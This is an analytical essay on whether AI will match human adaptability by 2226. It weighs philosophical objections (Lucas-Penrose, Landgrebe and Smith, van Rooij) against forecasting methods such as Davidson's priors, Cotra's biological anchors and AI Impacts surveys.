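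The best-known attempt to prove that the mind is not a machine relies on a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of assumptions and rules so exact that a machine could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, *G*, for a system *F*. *G* amounts to "*F* cannot prove this statement." If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts *G*, and *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore can't prove *G*, which makes *G* true.

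In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. So, he argued, for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement that the machine can't produce but people can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. Engineers could add the missing statement to the machine's assumptions, but that would make it a different machine with a different missing statement.

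The argument's weak point is that it requires a person to know that *F* is consistent. Without that knowledge, she can see only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, which a machine running *F* can also prove. If *F* describes her own mind, she has to know that she herself is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of this from inside the system. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper came out.

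Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, not as a policy. They drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He was right about people, but machines can make mistakes too. A language model may give two different answers to the same sum while the chips that run it follow their rules perfectly. The formal system describes what the chips do, and Gödel's theorem does not require the model's claims about arithmetic to be consistent. Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he replied to an earlier form of the argument by pointing out that people often give wrong answers.

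Paul Benacerraf replied that people can construct *G* only for a system they understand well. The system that describes a human mind might be so complicated that no human could find its *G*, so we could be machines without being able to tell which ones. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him look for it. C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, while other people can see that it is true, yet nobody concludes from this that they have a different kind of mind.

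The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* discusses a version in which he supposes that a formal system *F* captures his reasoning powers. He takes himself to know that his reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that he is *F*. He can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ can't prove that sentence, although it was meant to contain everything he could know on that assumption. Penrose concludes that *F* doesn't capture his reasoning. One could equally reject the strong claim that he knows his reasoning is sound. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) rejects both Lucas's version and Penrose's. It holds that the theorems alone do not imply that minds are not machines, and says that Gödel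 thought so too.

Penrose also infers that consciousness arises from quantum processes that science may need a revolution in physics to explain. He accepts the first premise but disputes the second, because in his view the brain is a physical system that no ordinary computer could match. But if brains use some unknown physics, engineers might one day build a machine that uses it too.

Even if Lucas were entirely right, it would matter little to this question, because he claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. Most people can learn new jobs without being able to follow Gödel's proof.

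### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible, call themselves strict materialists and accept the first premise. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the second premise in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and no adequate model of a human being is possible. They describe people and their surroundings as complex systems, which, among other things, exchange energy with their environment, respond to context and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and faster computers would not change that.

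Their formal argument centers on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100, and each round of a gamble multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left. A player who knew only the average would badly misjudge her own likely result.

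Machine learning, they argue, has a similar weakness. A model that does well on its training data will keep doing well only if later situations come from the same distribution. Human life doesn't meet that condition, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains can respond adequately to such processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If a brain can cope with the world without a complete mathematical model of it, then coping does not require one. They would answer that a brain does not run an algorithm. But an algorithm can be a procedure for learning, and whoever writes it has to specify how the system changes in response to events, not what the events will be. Their argument does not explain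 what brains do that no such procedure could do.

Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about two theoretical results that people use to defend the second premise. One is the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. As they note, the theorem shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes a fixed function, and a person's response to a joke changes once she has heard it.

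The other is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a quantum computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need equations for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, as well as their exact starting state, which nobody could measure.

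This seems a decisive objection to copying a particular person atom by atom. But adaptability can't depend on those details, because no two people share them. The molecules in a woman's brain rearrange from one minute to the next, and she can still find her way around an unfamiliar airport. Whatever makes her adaptable must survive this variation, and a machine would need to reproduce only that.

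Finally, they reply that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, and would be no better at predicting that world. But a person has the same limits. A machine with exactly a person's abilities and limits would match that person, which is all the forecast requires.

Much of their essay is about flawed benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made models look worse than they were. Other evidence, such as models that could recall reference solutions, suggests that the benchmark made models look better than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this supports their claim of impossibility, since a flawed test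 of an ability doesn't show that machines lack it.

They make a testable prediction that machines will fail on new data that developers can't train for, because in their view machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training material. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 tested this imperfectly, and the best models passed. Those models may have practised a lot on similar games, but their training data is very unlikely to have included the exact sequences.

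### A proof about learning from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) also challenges the second premise, using a theorem. It grants that cognition is a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle, but denies that anyone could build such a machine in practice by training it on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

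Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 4 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 4 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by some small margin *ε*. Her method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning the time and data required become astronomical as situations become more complex.

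The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive pairs, each consisting of a string of zeros and ones and a single digit. The task is to decide whether some short, fast program always predicts the digit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

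Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each digit as a behaviour. You would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best. If that program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

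*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the flaw in the step where the pairs change. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to succeed also on data from almost any source, provided a computer can generate the examples quickly. A method could fail that broader test and still work on human behaviour, just as a man who can't break codes may have learned to predict what his wife will say about a film.

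To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no program can feasibly learn to recognise those photographs, which programs have done since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

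Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. A learning method can have built-in assumptions that fit such patterns, and networks designed for images succeeded this way. The same reply applies to the no-free-lunch theorems. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that such data is hard to learn from.

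One possible repair is to note that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards. Some human behaviour would then be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out just any algorithm in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but their written working might also make the pattern easier to learn. If a woman encrypts a letter with a secret random key, no machine or other person can learn to predict the result.

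Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. But until somebody repairs van Rooij and colleagues' proof, it gives no reason to doubt the second premise. They direct their conclusion at the next few decades, but a sound proof would matter for much longer, because a task that needs astronomical resources would still be out of reach in two centuries. Even a sound proof would apply only to attempts to build a machine by learning from examples of what people do. It would not cover an engineer who also had detailed maps of the brain, or a machine that learned to cope with new situations without behaving much like a person.

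### Does it have to be alive?

For *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) put the title question to 17 neuroscientists. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, published the interviews on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. The answers ranged from "no" to "more flexible than humans". Only one person gave a plain no, but several answered a different question, such as whether flexible AI would be useful, so the interviews can't be treated as a poll. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos doubted that people could build something outside themselves that they don't yet understand. Dmitriy Aronov thought AI could completely replicate everything a human does. Xin Jin expected machines to do better than people once scientists understand how the brain learns, because machines don't get tired or need oxygen.

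Guillamón Vivancos's doubt applies to every machine if it is right. But although understanding helps, trial and selection can sometimes replace it. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries without knowing any genetics, and people have built language models even though nobody fully understands how they arrive at their answers.

André Fenton of New York University raised a biological objection. Living brains have many layers of activity below the firing of nerve cells, where genes switch on and off and cells make some proteins and suppress others. Fenton argued that these processes add noise and hidden variables to the brain, with effects that are unpredictable but still depend on experience. AI leaves all of this out, which he described as the whole point of AI. He said a machine might not need this complexity to drive a car, but it might help someone become a better political leader.

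On Fenton's account, biological variation carries traces of a person's past as well as noise, so a random-number generator alone could not replace it. A woman who went hungry as a child may respond to risk differently at fifty, for reasons she couldn't explain. Copies of a language model have no separate pasts. To meet the objection, engineers would have to build machines whose hidden states change over years of separate experience. That would be a large change to today's designs, but it would not require living cells. Fenton expected AI not to match human flexibility "for a very long time", but when asked whether it could in principle, he said "why not!"

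Other objections concern the body. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought draws on the parts of the brain that control perception and movement, and doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Landgrebe and Smith argue that much practical skill works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever collect training data about it. But a robot can collect data by acting and recording what happens, even if no person could put the skill into words. If intelligence does need a body, engineers would need to give their machines one.

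Nuria Vendrell-Llopis, another of the neuroscientists, thought motivation would be harder for AI than flexibility, because people still have to tell a system what to do. An animal that fails to adapt may starve, whereas a program loses nothing when it fails. But adaptability, as defined here, doesn't depend on who chose the goal. A soldier can adapt well while carrying out orders he would never have given. Motivation matters more when nobody has set a goal, as when a person notices a problem that isn't part of her job.

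Alison Barth pointed out that living things repair themselves and machines don't. Self-repair is an advantage in a long emergency, but future machines might be capable of it, and people can't repair themselves without limit either.

These objections reflect a general worry that a simulation is never the real thing, but that worry doesn't apply to adaptability. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated chess player can beat you, because winning only requires making the right moves. Adaptability is also a matter of what the machine does, so one that learns its way around an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as a person has adapted. The forecast doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything while it does so.

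### Objections to today's methods

Many well-known objections to AI would not apply to a machine of a different design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks now used to recognise images, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. In lectures, he has reasoned that if each fragment a model writes has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, then an answer of *n* fragments stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 fragments stays on course 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 fragments less than 1 percent of the time.

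The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. An error need not be permanent, because models can notice a mistake and go back, especially when they can run code and check the result. LeCun's second reason is harder to dismiss. Text contains only a small part of what a child learns by watching and handling things, so a system trained mainly on text may never understand the physical world well. He proposes building machines that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and he thinks that machines will eventually match people.

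Roitblat makes a similarly limited claim in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*. He discusses insight problems, which people solve by seeing them in a new way rather than by following steps. In one, a person must tie together two hanging strings that are too far apart to reach at once. The solution is to tie a screwdriver to one string and swing it like a pendulum. Progress toward such a solution is hard to detect, and most learning algorithms depend on detecting it. Roitblat concludes that computers will lag behind people "for some time" on problems that need creativity or common sense.

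The objections raised by Lucas and by Landgrebe and Smith would still hold if engineers threw away the current designs and started again. LeCun's and Roitblat's objections depend on those designs. So does the complaint by Barth and others that AI uses far too much energy, since the brain already shows that a physical system can be adaptable on very little. If LeCun is right, AI companies may lose years or decades on the wrong approach. That would matter a lot for a forecast for 2035, but a forecast for 2226 has to allow for several changes of method anyway.

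## Whether two centuries are enough

If some machine could match people, whether two centuries are enough depends on how long it takes to build one and whether anything stops the work. The simplest way to estimate the chance of success in the next two hundred years is to use only the past seventy years without success, leaving out nearly everything else people know about AI.

### An estimate from almost no information

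Davidson (2021) made such an estimate for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field, and who has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A minority of researchers think AGI already exists, but this definition is stricter than most.

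The method adapts a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to answer the question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. To represent complete ignorance of that chance, he in effect added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before he started counting. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial. Laplace's starting point would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore keeps the one imaginary success but adds many more imaginary failures. If the chance of success in the first year is *f*, their number is

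*v* = 1/*f* − 1

After *n* real years without AGI, the record contains *v* + *n* failures and one success, so the chance that the next year fails too is (*v* + *n*) / (*v* + *n* + 1). For the year after that, it is (*v* + *n* + 1) / (*v* + *n* + 2), and so on. When you multiply these fractions over *m* years, nearly everything cancels:

chance of no AGI in the next *m* years = (*v* + *n*) / (*v* + *n* + *m*)

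From 1956 to 2026, *n* is 70, and for a deadline of 2226, *m* is 200. If the first-year chance was 1/300, *v* is 299 and the chance of no AGI by 2226 is 369/569, or 65 percent, so the chance of AGI by then is 35 percent.

| Chance in the first year | *v* | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99 | 30% | 54% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 17% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 6% | 16% |

The probability ranges from about one in six to slightly better than even, depending on a number nobody can observe. Davidson's best guess for that number is 1/300, and he favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based this on comparisons between AGI and other projects. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers reached took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, but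 building AGI isn't much like proving a conjecture. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, points out in its explanation of his report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

Someone who gave AGI a 1/1000 chance of arriving in the first year of research would, after seventy years of failure, give it a 1/1070 chance of arriving in the next year, which is hardly a change. So the failure to build AGI since 1956 is a poor reason to think it is centuries away. In this framework, anyone who now gives a very low figure must have expected, before the project started, that it would take many centuries.

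Other choices change the figures moderately. If Davidson's imaginary record contains half a success instead of one, each failure counts for more, and the three estimates for 2226 fall to about 39, 28 and 14 percent. He also assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, 10 percent in his central case. Seventy failures raise that probability to 12 percent, which lowers the 35 percent estimate to 31 percent.

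Davidson's method doesn't depend on dividing the work on AGI into years. He can use monthly trials instead, with a lower chance of success in each, and get practically the same results. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Epoch AI's explanation, copied to the forum LessWrong) objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI and that the method is therefore useless. Nobody made a single attempt at AGI in 1956, but Davidson needs only a smooth spread of probability over how much work AGI will take. The commenter can still object that there is little evidence for any particular spread.

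The bigger weakness is that the imaginary hermit knows so little that the forecast should change as more information arrives. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) illustrates this with an infallible oracle. If you think an event has a 20 percent chance and ask the oracle about it, you will end up at 0 percent four times out of five and at 100 percent otherwise. Weaker evidence also tends to move people closer to certainty, although they can't know the direction beforehand. In 2021 Davidson thought the missing evidence should lower his figures for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 most of that evidence supports higher figures. Someone who had heard that machines now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people do would raise the estimate above 35 percent.

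### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1965, so counting the two years equally seems odd. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, and going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 may be about as much progress toward AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

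Research overall has grown by about 4.3 percent a year in the United States. Davidson's central figure for AI research is 11 percent, so he counts each calendar year of it as about two and a half ordinary years. If the chance of AGI in the first year of research is set at 1/300, this adjustment raises the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

Counting effort makes early success more likely but does not necessarily raise the chance of success by 2226. If the number of researchers kept growing by 11 percent a year until then, the same arithmetic would give a probability of 51 percent, compared with 35 percent if only years count. But the number would have grown about a billionfold, and there aren't enough people. If it instead grows at that rate for forty more years and then stays constant, the probability is 17 percent by 2066, compared with 10 percent if only years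 count, and 26 percent by 2226, compared with 35. The figure for 2226 is lower because the later years add little to an already enormous total, and the work done before 2026 now counts as a longer record of failure.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Counting this way raises his central estimate for 2036 to 15 percent, partly because he gives weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain. When he combines all three ways of counting with the chance that AGI is impossible, he gets 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

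### How much computing power would it take?

A more ambitious way to forecast AGI is to estimate how much computing power it requires and when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

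An anchor is a quantity of computation taken from biology. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a middling but very uncertain estimate. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so becoming a competent adult takes about 10^24 operations. Perhaps training a machine takes a similar amount. At the other extreme, perhaps engineers would have to repeat the work of evolution, which Cotra put at 10^41 operations by adding up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train.

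Cotra then estimated how fast computers would get cheaper, how fast budgets would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the same essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner.

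In 2026, six years after Cotra's report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the same blog, judged that her premises had been impressively accurate but her conclusion about twenty years too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Even 2040 is still in the future, so the judgment compares one forecast with another and may prove wrong. If it is right, a likely cause of her error is that she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. But forecasters may also adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks reasonable, in which case a better figure for algorithms would only have led her to change another input. Davidson says he sometimes lets his sense of a reasonable answer constrain his inputs.

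The anchor based on a human lifetime has been partly tested. Within a few years of GPT-3, developers trained models with more than 10^24 operations. These models were useful but did not learn like thirty-year-olds, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

### Growth that can't last

In the early 2020s, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew roughly four- or fivefold a year. Algorithms also improved. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Common estimates for language models are higher, at around threefold a year. Because a better algorithm has much the same effect as a bigger computer, the two rates multiply, and developers have had perhaps ten times as much effective computing power each year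 as the year before.

Nothing can grow fourfold every year until 2226, because it would end up 10^120 times as large, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would reach its limits much sooner. From 2012 to 2018, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. At that pace, a single training run would cost more than the world produces in a year by about 2035.

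Energy is another limit. A chip that does a trillion operations per joule, roughly what AI chips managed in the early 2020s, would need 10^29 joules to repeat the work of evolution, by Cotra's estimate. The Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about 18,000 years. Repeating that work within two centuries would take far more efficient machines or algorithms that need far fewer operations.

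However, two centuries leave room for much slower growth. If the largest training run grew only tenfold every decade from GPT-3 onwards, it would reach 10^41 operations by about 2195, provided chips became efficient enough. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a defence of Cotra's method on the blog Cold Takes, argues that some of her report's more extreme milestones will probably be reached this century. Her anchors are more useful for a forecast to 2226 than for choosing between 2035 and 2052, because the longer forecast needs only a rough upper limit on the difficulty.

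If AGI mostly needs more computing power, it should arrive within the next few decades, while computing power is growing fastest. If that growth ends without producing AGI, the remaining century and a half would depend on new ideas, which nobody knows how to forecast from trends in chips. This is a reason not to give every year of the two centuries the same chance of success, which the simplest version of Davidson's rule comes close to doing.

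### AI that does AI research

The wait could be much shorter if AI systems take over the research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says Google DeepMind's safety work assumes that automated research could plausibly produce more and better AI systems, which would then do still more research, in a runaway loop. The work also assumes that powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030.

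Whether such a loop would run away depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Davidson uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

rate of progress = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects new work. If *φ* is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes longer.

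Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of artificial researchers rises in proportion to *A*. Then the rate of progress is proportional to *A*^(1 + *φ*). If *φ* is above zero, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before, until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, limits progress. If *φ* is zero, every doubling takes equally long, and if it is below zero, each takes longer than the last. Davidson concludes that *φ* is less than 1 because, in the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose exponentially while technology improved by a roughly constant percentage each year. But *φ* could still be on either side of zero, so we can't tell from past research whether the doublings would get faster.

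Partial automation would speed up research less than it might seem. If machines did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Even so, if that speedup lasted until the 2226 deadline, the two centuries would contain a thousand years of work at the old pace. Putting *m* = 1,000 into Davidson's rule raises the estimate from 35 to 73 percent for a first-year chance of 1/300, and from 16 to 48 percent for 1/1000. People who expected a very long wait should therefore change their forecasts the most, proportionally.

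The evidence in 2026 was mixed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, many of them from leading AI companies. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. One expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited partly among those who had written about loops in which AI helps improve AI, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they have a stake in believing that their work will succeed.

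Trends in ordinary work support the optimists. Mertens and colleagues calculate that if recent progress continues, the best language models will complete most of the study's text-based tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because computing power, hardware and algorithms could all improve more slowly. Research may also be harder to automate than office work. In the 2026 trial described earlier, agents could do the engineering for AI research but could not produce results that the original researchers accepted. We would expect this if AI had taken over much of the labour but not yet the judgement, which could be the slow 20 percent.

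A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop, since artificial researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. In ten of the 25 interviews, researchers said companies must choose between using their limited computing power for research and selling it to customers.

Outsiders may find out late how much AI is contributing to AI research, because 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. Sarma and colleagues call how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and recommend that developers measure it in a standard way. They suggest that anyone who expects a long wait should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

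### Enough time, but no machine

Governments could ban work on such AI. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over whether regulators should draw red lines. To stop AI from matching human adaptability and unpredictability by 2226, a ban would have to cover every country capable of the work and last for most of the two centuries. A ten-year pause would take up only a twentieth of that period.

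Human reproductive cloning shows that a long halt is possible. Many countries ban it, and thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. But cloning people was never worth much money, and a machine that could do any job would be worth far more. A ban on AI might also get harder to enforce. If algorithms kept improving as they did for image recognition, a system that needs a huge data centre today would need 1/44 of the computing power in seven years and about 1/2,000 in fourteen. Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a cupboard full of chips. A ban that also stopped research on algorithms would avoid much of this problem, but it would have to cover what people do with ordinary computers.

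War or the collapse of industrial society could stop AI research. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers all over the world, so a large war could end production for years. It's much less clear that a war would end AI research for good. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and probably sped up the development of computers. After a collapse, survivors would still have books and broken machines to study, and might need a century to rebuild instead of the millennia it took the first time. Davidson counts each year of sustained research as a trial, so years without research can be subtracted. Losing fifty of the two hundred years lowers his central estimate from 35 to 29 percent. A collapse in 2076 from which research never recovered would lower it to 12 percent.

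Progress might also stop. Chips could reach their physical limits, investors could lose patience, and the remaining problems could be too hard for the people and machines working on them. This seems to me the most serious way the forecast could fail, because it requires no catastrophe or international agreement. A permanent stop would also be hard to distinguish from a long delay. An engineer in 1900 might have seen that steam engines had almost stopped improving and wrongly concluded that transport had too.

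Finally, there may be no demand for a machine as unpredictable as a person, though adaptability would be valuable in every home, hospital and building site. A hospital that buys a robot wants to know what it will do, and if two machines cope equally well with unfamiliar patients, it will buy the more predictable one. Regulators will probably prefer that one too. So developers will spend a great deal of money making their machines more predictable, and therefore less like people.

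But the claim about 2226 would hold if a single laboratory built such a machine, even without a mass market, and some people do want one. Psychologists already use the language model Centaur to imitate the participants in their experiments, and an imitation that is too predictable is a bad one. Pilots, negotiators and soldiers need practice opponents who don't do the same thing every time. Once adaptable machines are cheap, making one as hard to predict as a person may be a modest project. Lack of demand would matter most if human-like unpredictability needed decades of separate, expensive work, such as giving each machine its own long history.

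### Allowing for a disruption

Some forecasts assume that nothing will interrupt the work. The AI Impacts surveys, for instance, ask for the date of HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. To turn such a figure into a forecast about the actual future, you have to allow for the chance that the assumption is false. Let *p* be the probability that the machine exists by 2226 if there is no lasting disruption, *d* the probability of one, and *q* the probability that the machine exists by 2226 anyway if there is one. Then

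probability = (1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *q*

Suppose that *p* is 90 percent and *d* is 20 percent. If a disruption always prevented the machine, *q* would be zero and the result would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. But a war in 2190 can't prevent something that engineers built in 2060. If the disruption came too late in half of the cases where the machine would otherwise be built, *q* would be half of *p*, or 45 percent, and the result would be 81 percent. A disruption at an unknown date therefore lowers the result less if you expect the machine sooner.

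Small risks add up over two centuries. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the work stops for good becomes 18 percent over that time, and a one-in-two-hundred chance becomes 63 percent. Nobody can tell these two rates apart by looking at history, because the few centuries of science so far include no permanent stop.

A survey respondent who assumes that science continues without disruption should already have allowed for the possibility that progress runs out, so multiplying by a separate factor for that would count it twice and make the estimate too low. Unpredictability needs its own factor because HLMI doesn't include it. If there is a 90 percent chance that, once an adaptable machine exists, somebody also makes one that is as hard to predict as a person, the estimate falls from 72 percent to 65. Anyone who expects governments to require predictable machines should use a figure lower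 than 90 percent.

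## What surveys and forecasters say

No major survey has asked AI researchers when machines will be as adaptable as people, or as hard to predict. Every date the researchers have given is for a related milestone, such as a machine that does every task, fills every job or replaces a company's programmers.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the questions closest to adaptability are about single tasks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks as well as about HLMI and FAOL, and a few of the tasks test how fast a machine learns. These included beating human novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play, playing a random new computer game as well as a novice, and beating people at Go after no more practice games than they had played. In the combined forecast, the Atari task had at least even odds of being achieved within ten years, and the other two were expected in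 the 2020s or 2030s. So researchers expected machines to learn games as quickly as beginners do long before they expected them to do everything else.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in four survey rounds. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) documents this for the first three. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth round's answers, from December 2024. The table shows the year in which each round's combined forecast reaches 50 percent. The latest figures come from Portfolio, which also gives 2059 as the 2022 forecast for HLMI, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

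| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, researchers' forecast of the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. The passage of time accounts for eight of those years. The largest shift, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between them. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier.

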